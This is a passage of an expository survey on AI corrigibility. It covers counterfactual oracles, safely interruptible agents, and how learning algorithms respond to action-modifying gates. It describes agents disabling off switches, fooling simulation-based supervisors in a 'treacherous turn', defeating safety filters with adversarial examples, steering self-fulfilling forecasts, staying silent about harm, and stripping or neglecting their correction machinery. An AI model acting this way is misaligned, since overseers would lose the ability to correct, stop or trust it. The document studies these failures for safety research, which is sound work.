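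*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the design as a *twin network*, a diagram with two copies of the world. The answer affects what happens in the actual copy, but the score depends only on the outcome in the counterfactual copy, where nobody reads the answer. No chain of arrows runs from the answer through the actual world to the score, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world. The paper also diagrams an agent that judges its predicted futures by its current reward function, and so treats the specification as fixed. Everitt and colleagues expect the twin-network solution to work for incentive problems in many other contexts.

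### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation of 26 fictional companies. Company number i makes a profit of 26 − i if nobody sees a forecast. A published forecast sways investors and customers, and the profit becomes

0.7 × undisturbed profit + 0.6 × forecast

Their oracle is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It takes a company's identity as input and outputs a predicted profit. It learns only from erased episodes.

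Company 20 has an undisturbed profit of 6, so a well-trained oracle forecasts 6. Once that forecast is public, the company makes 4.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is 1.8 too low. A published forecast p comes true only if p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives p = 10.5. An oracle that instead learned from the results of published forecasts would forecast 7.8 next, which would produce a profit of 8.88, and its later forecasts would climb towards 10.5.

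The error curves show the same gap. The mean squared error falls to zero in erased episodes but not in published ones, however long the training lasts, because the network is learning to predict the undisturbed profit. The formula implies that a perfectly trained oracle misses each published profit by 0.3 times the undisturbed one, which gives a mean squared error of about 19 if the questions are spread evenly over the companies.

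The experiment confirms the derivation but hardly tests the safety claim, because no forecast in the simulation leads to an escape and a small network that fits profit figures has no way to manipulate anybody. It does clearly show the design's drawback, which is that publishing a forecast makes it wrong.

### Conditions and failures

Only the automated scorer processes an erased answer, so the oracle has an incentive to exploit any fault in the scorer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that nobody and nothing can manipulate the scorer. That assumption is more plausible when the answer is a single number than when it is a long text that a program has to interpret.

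The question must also have an outcome that can be checked when nobody has seen the answer. "Will this medical treatment work?" is useful only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure, so that the scorer has a result to compare with the forecast. Questions that take a long time to resolve are a problem for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues point out that advice on how to have a healthy climate in 100 years would take a century to check, which is one reason they consider other designs for such questions.

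Armstrong and O'Rourke also require the oracle to care only about its reward in the current episode. If it cared about rewards in later episodes, it could use the answers that people do read to influence how they score it in future.

Asking a second oracle after an erasure undermines the design. Suppose the first oracle's forecast for company 20 is erased and users ask another counterfactual oracle, which answers 6. They publish that answer, and the company makes 7.8. The first oracle can anticipate this, so its best answer rises from 6 to slightly under 7.8, because the second answer will occasionally be erased too. It reports E(F | E₁), but its users wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected profit with both answers hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid users to repeat a question after an erasure. This rule is easy to follow in a laboratory but would be hard to enforce on traders with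 access to several competing oracles. Their other proposal, an oracle restricted to a short list of safe answers, doesn't help here because people always read its answer.

### A blank screen in the planning world

Real erasures also leave users without answers they wanted. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman avoids this by erasing answers only in the planning world. His oracle can only display text on a screen. In the planning world, people always see a blank screen, whatever text the oracle chooses. The oracle predicts what will happen there over two time steps, picks the text that best describes the result, and displays it on the real screen.

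This is a full do-intervention, so the designers don't need a random draw to make conditioning work. The second-oracle problem remains, because people in the planning world may consult another oracle when they see a blank screen. The learning system also has to predict how people respond to a blank screen when nobody has ever shown them one. Other designs have a similar shortage of data. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when the screen displayed the answer to an unrelated question. Such an answer gives people no more information about the present question than a blank screen would.

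He also gives a good reason to want such forecasts. Someone who asks an oracle to identify future risks hopes the predictions will prove false because people read them and act. For that purpose, the most useful forecast describes what would happen without the warning.

### When the reader wants the actual future

The design is less suited to other questions. For example, an investor in company 20 wants to know what it will earn, but its earnings depend on the forecast. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that the premise "I will never learn this answer" is false from the moment somebody asks, because they intend to read it. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the counterfactual answer describes what would happen if they never read it, rather than what will happen once they do.

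The alternative is a forecast that accounts for the effect of its own publication. Heitzig connects this with a debate over whether anyone can publicly predict social events. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that it was impossible, and the philosopher Karl Popper later described how a prediction can influence the event it predicts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, replied that a correct public prediction can exist. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so if the event's probability responds smoothly to the forecast, some forecast in that range matches the resulting probability.

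When a prediction affects its own outcome, more than one answer may be accurate. Heitzig imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If the oracle announces 10%, her chance of success becomes 10%, and the same is true of 80% or 90%. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine which number the oracle should report, and a capable system could learn to choose the one that leads to the world it prefers. In a more extreme example from Everitt and colleagues, a trusted oracle predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, the company collapses as a result, and the oracle receives full reward for accuracy.

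Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of values instead of choosing one. The set must contain exactly the outcomes that could follow if readers adopted any part of it as their answer, including the outcome if the oracle told them nothing. He proves that a smallest such set always exists and has the oracle report it, so the oracle has nothing to choose. If the answer must be an interval and people's reactions meet certain conditions, it runs from the outcome with no forecast, which is the counterfactual oracle's answer, to the self-fulfilling value that repeated forecasting would reach. For company 20, that would be 6 to 10.5.

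Such answers can be vague or lopsided. In a worked version of the startup example, the chance of success is 40% if the oracle says nothing. Heitzig's smallest set then includes 10% but not 80% or 90%, because repeated forecasts starting from 40% sink towards 10%. A variant that must include all three self-fulfilling values covers everything from 10% to 90%, a range too wide to help an investor much. Heitzig supports the proposal with proofs and this numerical example, but leaves open how an oracle would learn the effects of answers it never gives.

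### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

The Scientist AI programme aims to build a system that predicts the world without having goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) takes up Armstrong and O'Rourke's approach. Users could ask how likely an event is, assuming the AI's output has no influence, for example because somebody deletes it immediately. The paper warns that if this assumption contradicts the AI's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any number could count as correct. Actually erasing some answers avoids this problem because the assumption is then sometimes true. The proposal also uses a second copy of the AI to judge whether showing people the answer would do harm, without altering the answer.

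*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) puts more of the protection into training. Its Predictor learns to estimate the probability of statements, given a fixed body of data. Training must never reward or select a version of the Predictor for the effects its published answers would have, a property the paper calls *consequence invariance*. LawZero, the research organisation where Bengio works, presents this approach as an alternative to today's assistants. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training models to please people makes them "care" about the consequences of their outputs, which leads to flattery and unintended goals.

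The Predictor can account for people reading its answers, because it treats releasing an answer as a do-intervention and can forecast the effects. For company 20, it could predict a profit of 6 if it stays silent and 7.8 if it publishes a forecast of 6. A separate program, the Scaffold, decides what to release and looks for a forecast that will still be right once people know it, which for company 20 is 10.5. The public may therefore still get a self-fulfilling forecast, but training gave the Predictor no reason to aim for one. If several values qualify, the Scaffold has to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. Heitzig offers his own rule for this step, but notes that it produces a set, while the Scaffold releases one output.

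The Scaffold also withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of a specified harm by at least a threshold amount. For example, an answer that doubles a 1% risk raises the log-odds by about 0.7.

One of the paper's examples shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and any forecast that gives "up" a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 comes true. A predictor could steer the number to a target of 5 by making "up" likely below 5 and "down" likely above it, and all of its forecasts would be accurate. Formally, consequence invariance requires a predictor to treat futures alike if its starting assumptions don't distinguish between them. This example is symmetric around zero, so a predictor that pulls the number towards 5 on one side of zero must pull it equally towards −5 on the other, and can't bring it to 5 from everywhere. But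 it could still steer the number to zero, which the symmetry leaves unchanged, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

The main theorem concerns predictors that go wrong by accident. It bounds the probability of training a dangerous Predictor at C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of Predictors with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The theorem follows easily from these definitions, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that both numbers are small.

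For R, Bengio and colleagues describe a Predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages for safety. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, only one Predictor in 10^20000 would make all 10,000. They stress that the figure is illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors probably wouldn't be close to independent, because one blind spot about a certain kind of manipulation could cause most of them. For C, they argue that training doesn't directly favour dangerous Predictors once it stops rewarding consequences, but they haven't measured how much it might favour them by accident.

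LawZero says in *The Scientist AI* that it is building the system. The 2026 paper makes a theoretical case for it and reports no measurements of a trained Predictor. The step that prepares the training data, by separating facts from claims somebody made, exists only as a list of requirements. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the theory by searching for dangerous Predictors among many with similar training loss. Finding many dangerous ones would refute the claim that R is small, but they concede that finding none would not prove it.

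## Agents that ignore changes made to their actions

Designers can hide an oracle's answers, but an AI that runs a plant has to act, and people may need to overrule some of its actions. They can use the specification as a gate between the AI and the plant. If the AI chooses an action that the specification forbids, the gate carries out a permitted one instead. This limits what the AI can do without changing how any result is scored. But an AI that learns from experience gets less reward where the gate replaces its actions, so it may learn to avoid those situations or to disable the gate. Some learning rules prevent this by ignoring the gate, so the AI learns as if it could always carry out the action it chose.

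### Interruptions that teach the agent nothing

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it rains, somebody shuts the robot down outside and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward for that trip. Fetching is therefore worth 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside. It treats the shutdowns as part of its task, although its owners never meant to discourage it from going out.

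Orseau and Armstrong first change what an interruption does. Instead of altering the robot's surroundings, it temporarily replaces the robot's policy with a fixed *interruption policy*, such as standing still. In state s, the agent then performs action a with probability

θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy. I(s) is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the chance that the agent then obeys.

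θ has to start below 1, because an agent that people always stop at the same door never finds out what is behind it. Over time θ rises towards 1. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n counts the agent's visits to the state and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the button works nine times in ten on the hundredth visit and 99 times in 100 on the ten-thousandth. During early training, then, people have to put up with a stop button that sometimes fails.

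An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions, it ends up with a policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends this idea to several agents that learn at the same time.

Orseau and Armstrong give an example of what can go wrong, using two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action a earns 1 and leads to state 2, where the agent can keep earning 1 per step, or 0 when people interrupt it. Action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in state 1, where nobody interrupts. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 2 and always choosing b is worth 1.8. If people interrupt at least half the time in state 2, choosing a is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes the interruptions into account chooses b. A safely interruptible agent keeps choosing a, even though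 b would be worth more.

Two standard learning algorithms behave differently here. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows if the agent does a in state s. After each step, they move the entry for the latest state and action towards

reward + γ × (value of the next state)

Q-learning updates its estimates using the highest value among the actions available in the next state. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually performs next. If an interruption makes that action a bad one, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the action that led to that state, and the agent learns to avoid the state. Q-learning still uses the highest value, so the interruption doesn't affect its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa with a small change to the update, which samples the next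 action from the agent's own policy even if an interruption forced the agent to take a different one.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run this agent, but they offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward.

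"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves scheduled interruptions as an open problem. If people stop a robot every night at 2 a.m., they want it not to resist, and also to finish its task or put down what it is carrying beforehand. An agent that plans as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare. Holtman's car factory wasted production for much the same reason when it built equipment just before an update made that equipment useless.

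### A decision process with a gate in it

The formula above covers a gate that takes over with a probability based on the present state. Real overseers may do more, such as testing how the agent would behave in other states. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) introduces a model that covers both cases.

They start from a Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P_S(s′ | s, a) of reaching each next state, a reward R(s, a) and a discount factor γ. A *modified-action Markov decision process* adds an action-selection function:

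P_A(a | π, s)

P_A(a | π, s) is the probability that the agent performs action a in state s when its policy is π. The *chosen policy* is π, and the *executed policy* is the one the agent actually follows, given by P_A. Langlois and Everitt call these the virtual and empirical policies. Without a gate, P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s), so the two are the same.

A simple gate gives forbidden actions a probability of zero and scales up the rest. Suppose the plant's AI would make 30 units with probability 0.6, 10 units with probability 0.3 and 5 units with probability 0.1, and the cap is 10 units. The gate removes the 30-unit option and divides the other probabilities by 0.4, so the plant makes 10 units with probability 0.75 and 5 units with probability 0.25.

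P_A depends on the whole policy π, which makes the model much more general. For example, a supervisor can run the policy in a simulator and decide from the result what to allow in reality. If the policy is a neural network, the supervisor can try to interpret its internal activations and let the agent proceed only if they look acceptable. P_A can also describe changes that nobody intended, such as those caused by a worn joint in a robot arm or by errors from compressing a policy to fit on cheaper hardware.

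### Which action comes next

Reinforcement learning has several definitions of the best policy. They are equivalent in an ordinary Markov decision process, but Langlois and Everitt prove that they can differ when there is a gate, because they rest on different assumptions about the agent's next action.

*Direct reward maximisation* tries out whole policies and keeps the ones that get the most reward. Evolution strategies, which repeatedly vary a policy and favour the better variants, work this way. The measured reward already includes the gate's effects, so the best policy is the one that gets the most reward with the gate in place.

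*Bellman optimality* is the objective behind Q-learning. It asks for a table that satisfies

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

and a policy that picks the action with the highest entry. P_A appears nowhere in these conditions. They are the same conditions that define the best policy without a gate, so they have the same solution. The proof takes one line, but Langlois and Everitt consider it one of their more significant results, since it covers every gate the model can express.

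The *virtual policy value* replaces the maximum with an average over the actions the agent would choose in the next state:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π

P_A is again absent, and the best policy again ignores the gate. The corresponding algorithm, Virtual Sarsa, works like the repaired Sarsa.

The *empirical policy value* uses the same equation but draws a′ from P_A, so it averages over the actions the agent will actually perform and correctly accounts for the gate in every later step. But the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, and each estimate is calculated as if the agent gets to perform that action now, so the agent ignores the gate in the present step. Empirical Sarsa has this objective.

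This half-awareness can leave the agent with no stable policy. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which action 1 is worth 2, action 2 is worth −2, and action 3 earns 1 and returns the agent to the same choice, with γ = 0.9. The gate turns action 3 into action 2, but only if the policy always chooses action 3. For an agent that always chooses action 1, action 3 looks better, at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Once the agent always chooses action 3, the gate changes its next action to action 2, so action 3 is worth 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8 and action 1 looks better again. A policy that mixes actions 1 and 3 isn't stable either, because action 3 is then always worth more than action 1.

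| Objective | Algorithm | Accounts for the gate now | Accounts for the gate later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reward maximisation | Evolution strategies | yes | yes |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | no | yes |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | no | no |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | no | no |

An agent that ignores changes to its actions in effect plans under a do-intervention that sets P_A, which describes how its actions are modified, to "no modification". Holtman's safety interlock agent gets a similar result by using a planning world that its designers define by hand without a stop mode. A Q-learner needs no planning world because its update rule already ignores changes to its actions.

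When the specification is fixed, an AI that plans under do(cap = 10) tries to score well under the present cap, whereas an AI that ignores its gate plans as if there were no cap and may ask for 30 units in every period. The gate has to stop it every time, and the AI has no reason to keep the gate working.

### Two ways round a gate

An agent that does account for a gate can avoid its restrictions in two ways. It can steer towards states where the gate is less restrictive, for example by hiding from its overseer or disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt say that a learning algorithm has an *adversarial state incentive* if it prefers policies that do this. The agent can also influence the gate's current decision, by choosing actions that don't trigger it or by having a policy that looks harmless to whoever inspects it. An algorithm that prefers such policies has an *adversarial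 policy incentive*. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes an agent with both incentives as one that tries to obscure its policy and disable its off switch.

Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment in which something like this happened. Overseers trained a filter to block an agent's dangerous actions, and the agent learned to produce adversarial examples that defeated the filter.

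A causal influence diagram that treats P_A as a variable shows where each incentive comes from. One chain of arrows runs from P_A through the policy to the reward, because the gate affects what the algorithm learns. Another runs from P_A to the reward without passing through the policy, because the gate also changes the actions directly. The agent can gain by responding to the gate only if both chains exist. The diagram allows an adversarial policy incentive if the chains meet before the first has passed through a state, and an adversarial state incentive if they meet at a state or later.

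Direct reward maximisation allows both incentives. Empirical Sarsa allows only the state incentive, because it ignores the gate's effect on the current action. The diagram for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa lacks the second chain, and neither incentive can arise.

### The agent that behaves in simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in Simulation-Oversight, an environment they designed. The agent first chooses between doing a task in a simulator (Sim) and doing it in reality (Real). To make sure it explores both, the environment sends it to the opposite place 10% of the time. The agent can then complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing it honestly earns 0 in Sim and 2 in Real, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 in Sim and 3 in Real. The agent can also abort, which earns −3.

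A supervisor guards the real task. Whenever the agent reaches Real, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in Sim, and if the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the agent in Real to abort. The supervisor never checks what the agent is about to do in Real.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm in 100 runs of 10^7 steps. All 100 runs of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The expected returns below follow from the undiscounted rewards.

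| Algorithm | First choice | In Sim | In Real | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | exploit | exploit | 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | exploit | exploit | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | complete | exploit | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | complete | complete | 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 |

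Q-learning values its first choice at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, which would be correct if there were no supervisor. In the actual environment, the supervisor catches the agent every time it reaches Real, but Q-learning never adjusts. Because of how the program broke ties, both Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa started with the honest policy and then learned policies with a much lower return.

Empirical Sarsa correctly predicts that it would have to abort in Real, so it goes to Sim, where nobody checks. If the environment sends it to Real anyway, it still tries to exploit the flaw. Evolution strategies need far more training data but find the highest-reward policy, which is to behave well in the simulator and exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates only until it has the chance to do otherwise.

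They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low returns, because these agents make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor. The argument is good while people are still testing a system and can correct the reward. It is weaker once the system is in use, since an agent that the supervisor stops nine times in ten gets very little done, and any lapse by the supervisor lets the agent exploit the flaw.

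### The off switch and the whisky

The other two environments come from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small grids that each isolate one safety problem. The agent moves one cell at a time, loses 1 point per step and earns 50 for reaching a goal.

In Off-Switch, the path to the goal passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held until the episode ends. The agent can disable the interruptions by pressing a button elsewhere on the grid, but this makes its route longer. The designers want an agent that does not press the button.

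In Whisky-Gold, a flask of whisky lies on the direct route to the gold. Drinking it earns 5 points, but afterwards 90% of the agent's moves are random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. The designers want the agent to walk around the flask.

Langlois and Everitt rebuilt both environments with small changes. They used a smaller grid for Whisky-Gold. Random stumbling hurts the agent's performance less on a small grid, so they biased the drunken moves away from the gold. They report 15 training runs and 10^8 steps, although their appendix lists 10 runs of 10^7.

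No algorithm did what the designers wanted in both environments. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch.

An algorithm that ignores correction by valuing states as if the chosen actions will always be executed also ignores damage to itself, because in this model both interruptions and drunkenness make the executed action differ from the chosen one. Q-learning values the state after the whisky as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold, so drinking it seems to gain 5 points with no drawback. It also values the cell with the interruption as if the agent could walk straight through, so pressing the button seems to waste steps.

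Suppose the plant's AI can raise output this month by running the valves so hard that they later stick and respond to only some of its commands. If its learning rule handles the sticking like any other change to its actions, the AI will count the extra output but ignore the harm from the sticking valves.

### Which action goes into the record

As a remedy, Langlois and Everitt suggest that designers train the agent on the action it chose, not the one it carried out. Suppose the drunken agent chooses to go right and stumbles left. If the designers record "left", the agent learns what moving left does but nothing about being drunk. If they record "right", it learns that choosing right while drunk often takes it left. Q-learning then takes drunkenness into account as a fact about the environment, like a slippery floor, and the agent avoids the whisky.

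Designers can therefore record the executed action for changes they want the agent to ignore and the chosen action for changes they want it to learn from. In the plant, they could record each command between the gate and the valves. The AI would then ignore the gate's changes but still learn that worn valves stick.

The remedy is limited because, as Langlois and Everitt state, a modification can be treated as part of the environment only if it depends solely on the state and what the policy does in that state. The supervisor in Simulation-Oversight reacts in Real to what the policy would do in Sim, so a description of Real alone cannot account for the supervisor's reaction. In practice, the designers also have to decide in advance which changes are correction and which are damage, and the two have to happen at separate points. If operators stop the plant by jamming its valves, the AI would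 also learn about the stop from a record taken before the valves, and would have a reason to prevent it.

### A gate that never lets anything through

According to the theorems, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa eventually reach the gate-ignoring policy if the agent keeps performing every action in every state. The condition applies to executed actions, so the gate can prevent it from being met by changing what the agent does. Langlois and Everitt warn that the usual exploration method, sometimes choosing actions at random, doesn't guarantee that the condition will hold.

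An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for safety. The plant's AI can make 10 or 30 units a period, but the gate changes every request for 30 to 10. The AI can also spend one period switching off the gate, during which it produces nothing. Suppose γ is 0.9 and every entry in the table starts at 0.

Making 30 units a period with the gate off is worth 30/(1 − 0.9) = 300, while making 10 with the gate on is worth 100. The AI never makes 30 units while the gate is on, so the Q-table entry for that action stays at 0. Switching off the gate is worth 0.9 × 300 = 270, compared with 100 for leaving it on, so the Q-learner learns to switch it off.

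Suppose the gate occasionally lets a request for 30 units through. The AI learns that making 30 units with the gate on is also worth 300, which is more than 270, so it leaves the gate alone and keeps requesting 30. It is indifferent to the gate only because the gate has sometimes failed.

Simulation-Oversight met the condition because the agents explored at random 10% of the time throughout training. About 7% of the time, a fully trained Q-learner still did something other than exploit in Sim, and the supervisor let its real choice stand. A designer who can't accept such failures might let the agent learn about forbidden actions in a simulator. Leike and colleagues mention one such proposal, which continues the episode in simulation after each interruption.

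### Beyond small tables

The proofs cover agents with a separate table entry for every state and action. Leike and colleagues had already tested agents with small neural networks in both environments, training them for a million steps. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning for neural networks, ignored the interruptions and drank the whisky. A version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update avoided the whisky. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. These results agree with the later theory where it applies.

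However, Rainbow's indifference depended on how it was implemented. Leike and colleagues had to change their program so that it learned from the executed action and not the one the agent had proposed. They also left out Rainbow's standard multi-step updates, which base each estimate on several steps of real experience. With three-step updates, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, because the rewards from its drunken steps entered the estimate directly. Interruptions could presumably affect the estimate in the same way. Even without neural networks, Virtual Sarsa was somewhat unstable in Off-Switch, where individual runs switched back and forth between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attributed this to a fixed learning rate.

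Whether an agent ignores changes to its actions depends on whether its objective uses the executed action when valuing the next step. Leike and colleagues had explained the pattern by the distinction between off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, and on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa, which learn about the policy they follow. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction does not explain the pattern, since Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores the gate.

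Engineers who build gates for robots and vehicles often want the agent to take the gate into account. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews systems in which a verifier checks each action and substitutes a safe one when it can't prove that the original is safe. The paper lists 17 general-purpose methods that replace an unsafe action or move it to the nearest safe one. Only two of these learn from the executed action alone. Eleven learn from the action the agent proposed, and six of those add a penalty whenever the verifier changes the action.

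Krasowski and colleagues tested such gates with five learning algorithms on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All the gated agents stayed safe, and penalising them when the verifier stepped in improved their training. The penalty also gives an agent a direct reason to keep the verifier from stepping in. A simulated drone can do that only by flying safely, but an agent that could mislead its verifier would have another way to avoid the penalty. The setting that works best for a drone may therefore be wrong for a more capable system.

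Policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that earned more reward, are the least settled case and the usual choice for reinforcement learning on language models. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that search over policies can easily be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1 and a gate that favoured whichever actions the policy chose least. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa ignored the gate, always chose the best action and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies mostly chose the worst action and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the first two actions and averaged −0.54, so it neither ignored the gate nor took advantage of it. Langlois and Everitt show no general result for REINFORCE and leave a precise account to future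 work.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, argue that in most reinforcement learning the training process is the agent, because the finished policy is frozen and can't adapt if its actions begin to have different effects. If so, a policy won't have adapted to a gate that engineers add only after training, whichever algorithm produced the policy. But a language model can change its behaviour within a single task if it reads in its instructions that a filter checks its commands. The theorems about Q-learning don't predict what such a model will do, though shutdown tests can show whether a particular model resists being shut down.

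## Why such an agent has no reason to maintain the specification machinery

An AI that ignores its gate has no reason to keep the gate working. More broadly, an AI that plans as if its specification could not change has no reason to preserve the reviewers, their office or the link that carries their decisions to the plant. People need all of these to work for as long as they want to be able to correct the AI.

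### Two more plans for the plant

Numbers for "strip" and "maintain" show the size of the problem. "Strip" dismantles the equipment in the review office and uses the parts in the plant, for a net gain of 1. "Maintain" spends 1 on repairing the same equipment, which is wearing out. Otherwise both plans run the plant as "work" does. Under do(cap = 10), the scores are:

| Plan | First period | Second period | Other gains and costs | Score |
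|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip | 10 | 10 | +1 | 21 |
| Work | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Maintain | 10 | 10 | −1 | 19 |
| Persuade | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

"Persuade" has fallen to last place, but "strip" now comes first, and "maintain" scores less than doing nothing about the equipment.

Suppose the reviewers decide to lower the cap to 5 for the second period. If the AI has chosen "maintain", the new cap arrives and the plant makes 5 units. If it has chosen "strip", the new cap never arrives, so the AI keeps applying the last one it received and the plant makes 10. This difference is why people installed the link, but it adds nothing to the score of "maintain", because the edited model keeps the cap at 10 in both cases.

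Anything that matters only through its effect on the fixed node has no effect on the score. This includes every benefit of working machinery, because the machinery exists to determine and deliver the specification. Repairs, however, take labour and parts away from production, which does count towards the score. A plan that devotes any resources to the machinery therefore scores lower than an otherwise identical plan that doesn't, and a plan that recovers anything of value from the machinery scores higher than one that leaves it alone.

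An AI without the intervention would not reliably maintain the link either. If it expected the reviewers to lower the cap to 5, "work" would earn 15 and "strip" 21, so it would gain 6 by cutting the link. If it expected them to raise the cap to 30, "work" would earn 40 and "strip" still 21, so it would protect the link. The intervention replaces a motive that depends on the expected change, and can be very strong, with a weak one that is always present. This makes the AI safer because designers can outweigh a temptation worth 1 unit more easily than one with no upper limit, though 1 unit is still enough to decide what the AI does if they don't offset it.

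### How the machinery can fail

"Strip" is the most obvious way to lose the machinery, but there are others. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman gives the example of a paperclip-making agent that takes its input terminal apart for spare parts or scrap metal. His ITC agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it still has a reason to turn the terminal's atoms into paperclips. In his 2020 work, Holtman also describes the risk that an agent specialises too far and dismantles every tool its current reward function doesn't need, including tools the next one will need.

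The specification machinery can decay without any action from the AI. Cables corrode, and reviewers retire without anyone training their successors. Holtman notes that a shutdown procedure can also go out of date when the agent redesigns the factory it was meant for. The plan "Work" already lets the machinery decay, because it includes no maintenance.

The AI may also damage the machinery as a side effect of doing something else, for instance by digging through a cable to lay a pipe. In Holtman's example, an agent tries to write a high production count directly into the input registers of its own computer. It is mostly indifferent to the hardware between those registers and the ones that hold its outputs, so it may push some of that hardware aside and crash the computer, along with the safety software running on it.

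Reviewers can only act on what they know, and much of what they know about the plant may come from the AI. Under do(cap = 10), the AI gains nothing by either misleading or informing them. If it notices that emissions are killing fish downstream, and reporting this would reduce its output by 0.1 units, it scores 0.1 higher by staying silent.

Finally, the AI may build other machines that lack the channel. Suppose it adds a second production line with its own controller. Connecting that controller to the review office costs extra, so the AI leaves the connection out. The reviewers can still change the cap on the first line, but the second runs under the old cap indefinitely.

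A penalty can deter stripping and careless damage because both are actions. Decay and silence happen when the AI does nothing, so they will stop only if it has a positive reason to act.

### What utility indifference leaves out

The objection predates Holtman's designs. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair or report broken safety measures. They also wanted it to preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds new systems, so it may create other agents only if they are corrigible too.

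They then set five criteria for the utility function of an agent with a shutdown button. The agent must shut down when somebody presses the button, and it must have no incentive to prevent or cause a press. It must build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should pursue its normal goal. This list keeps the requirement about other agents but omits the one about repairs, so a design could meet all five criteria and still let the button stop working.

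Utility indifference, Armstrong's proposal for such an agent, pays the agent for what it loses through a press. In their simplest model, Soares and colleagues set the reward for shutting down equal to the most the agent could have earned if nobody had pressed the button. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, has the agent calculate the payment itself at the moment of the press:

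compensation = V_N − V_S

This has the same form as his balancing term. V_N and V_S are the expected totals an agent could still earn with the normal goal and the shutdown goal, respectively.

Suppose the plant has a button that stops it after the first period, and the shutdown goal awards 4 points for closing the valves safely. If nobody presses the button, the AI earns 10 + 10 = 20. If someone does, it earns 10 in the first period, compensation of 10 − 4 = 6, and 4 for the valves, which also adds up to 20.

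Now suppose the button is broken and a repair costs 1. If the AI leaves it alone, nobody can press it and the AI earns 20. If the AI repairs it, and people then press it with probability q, the AI earns

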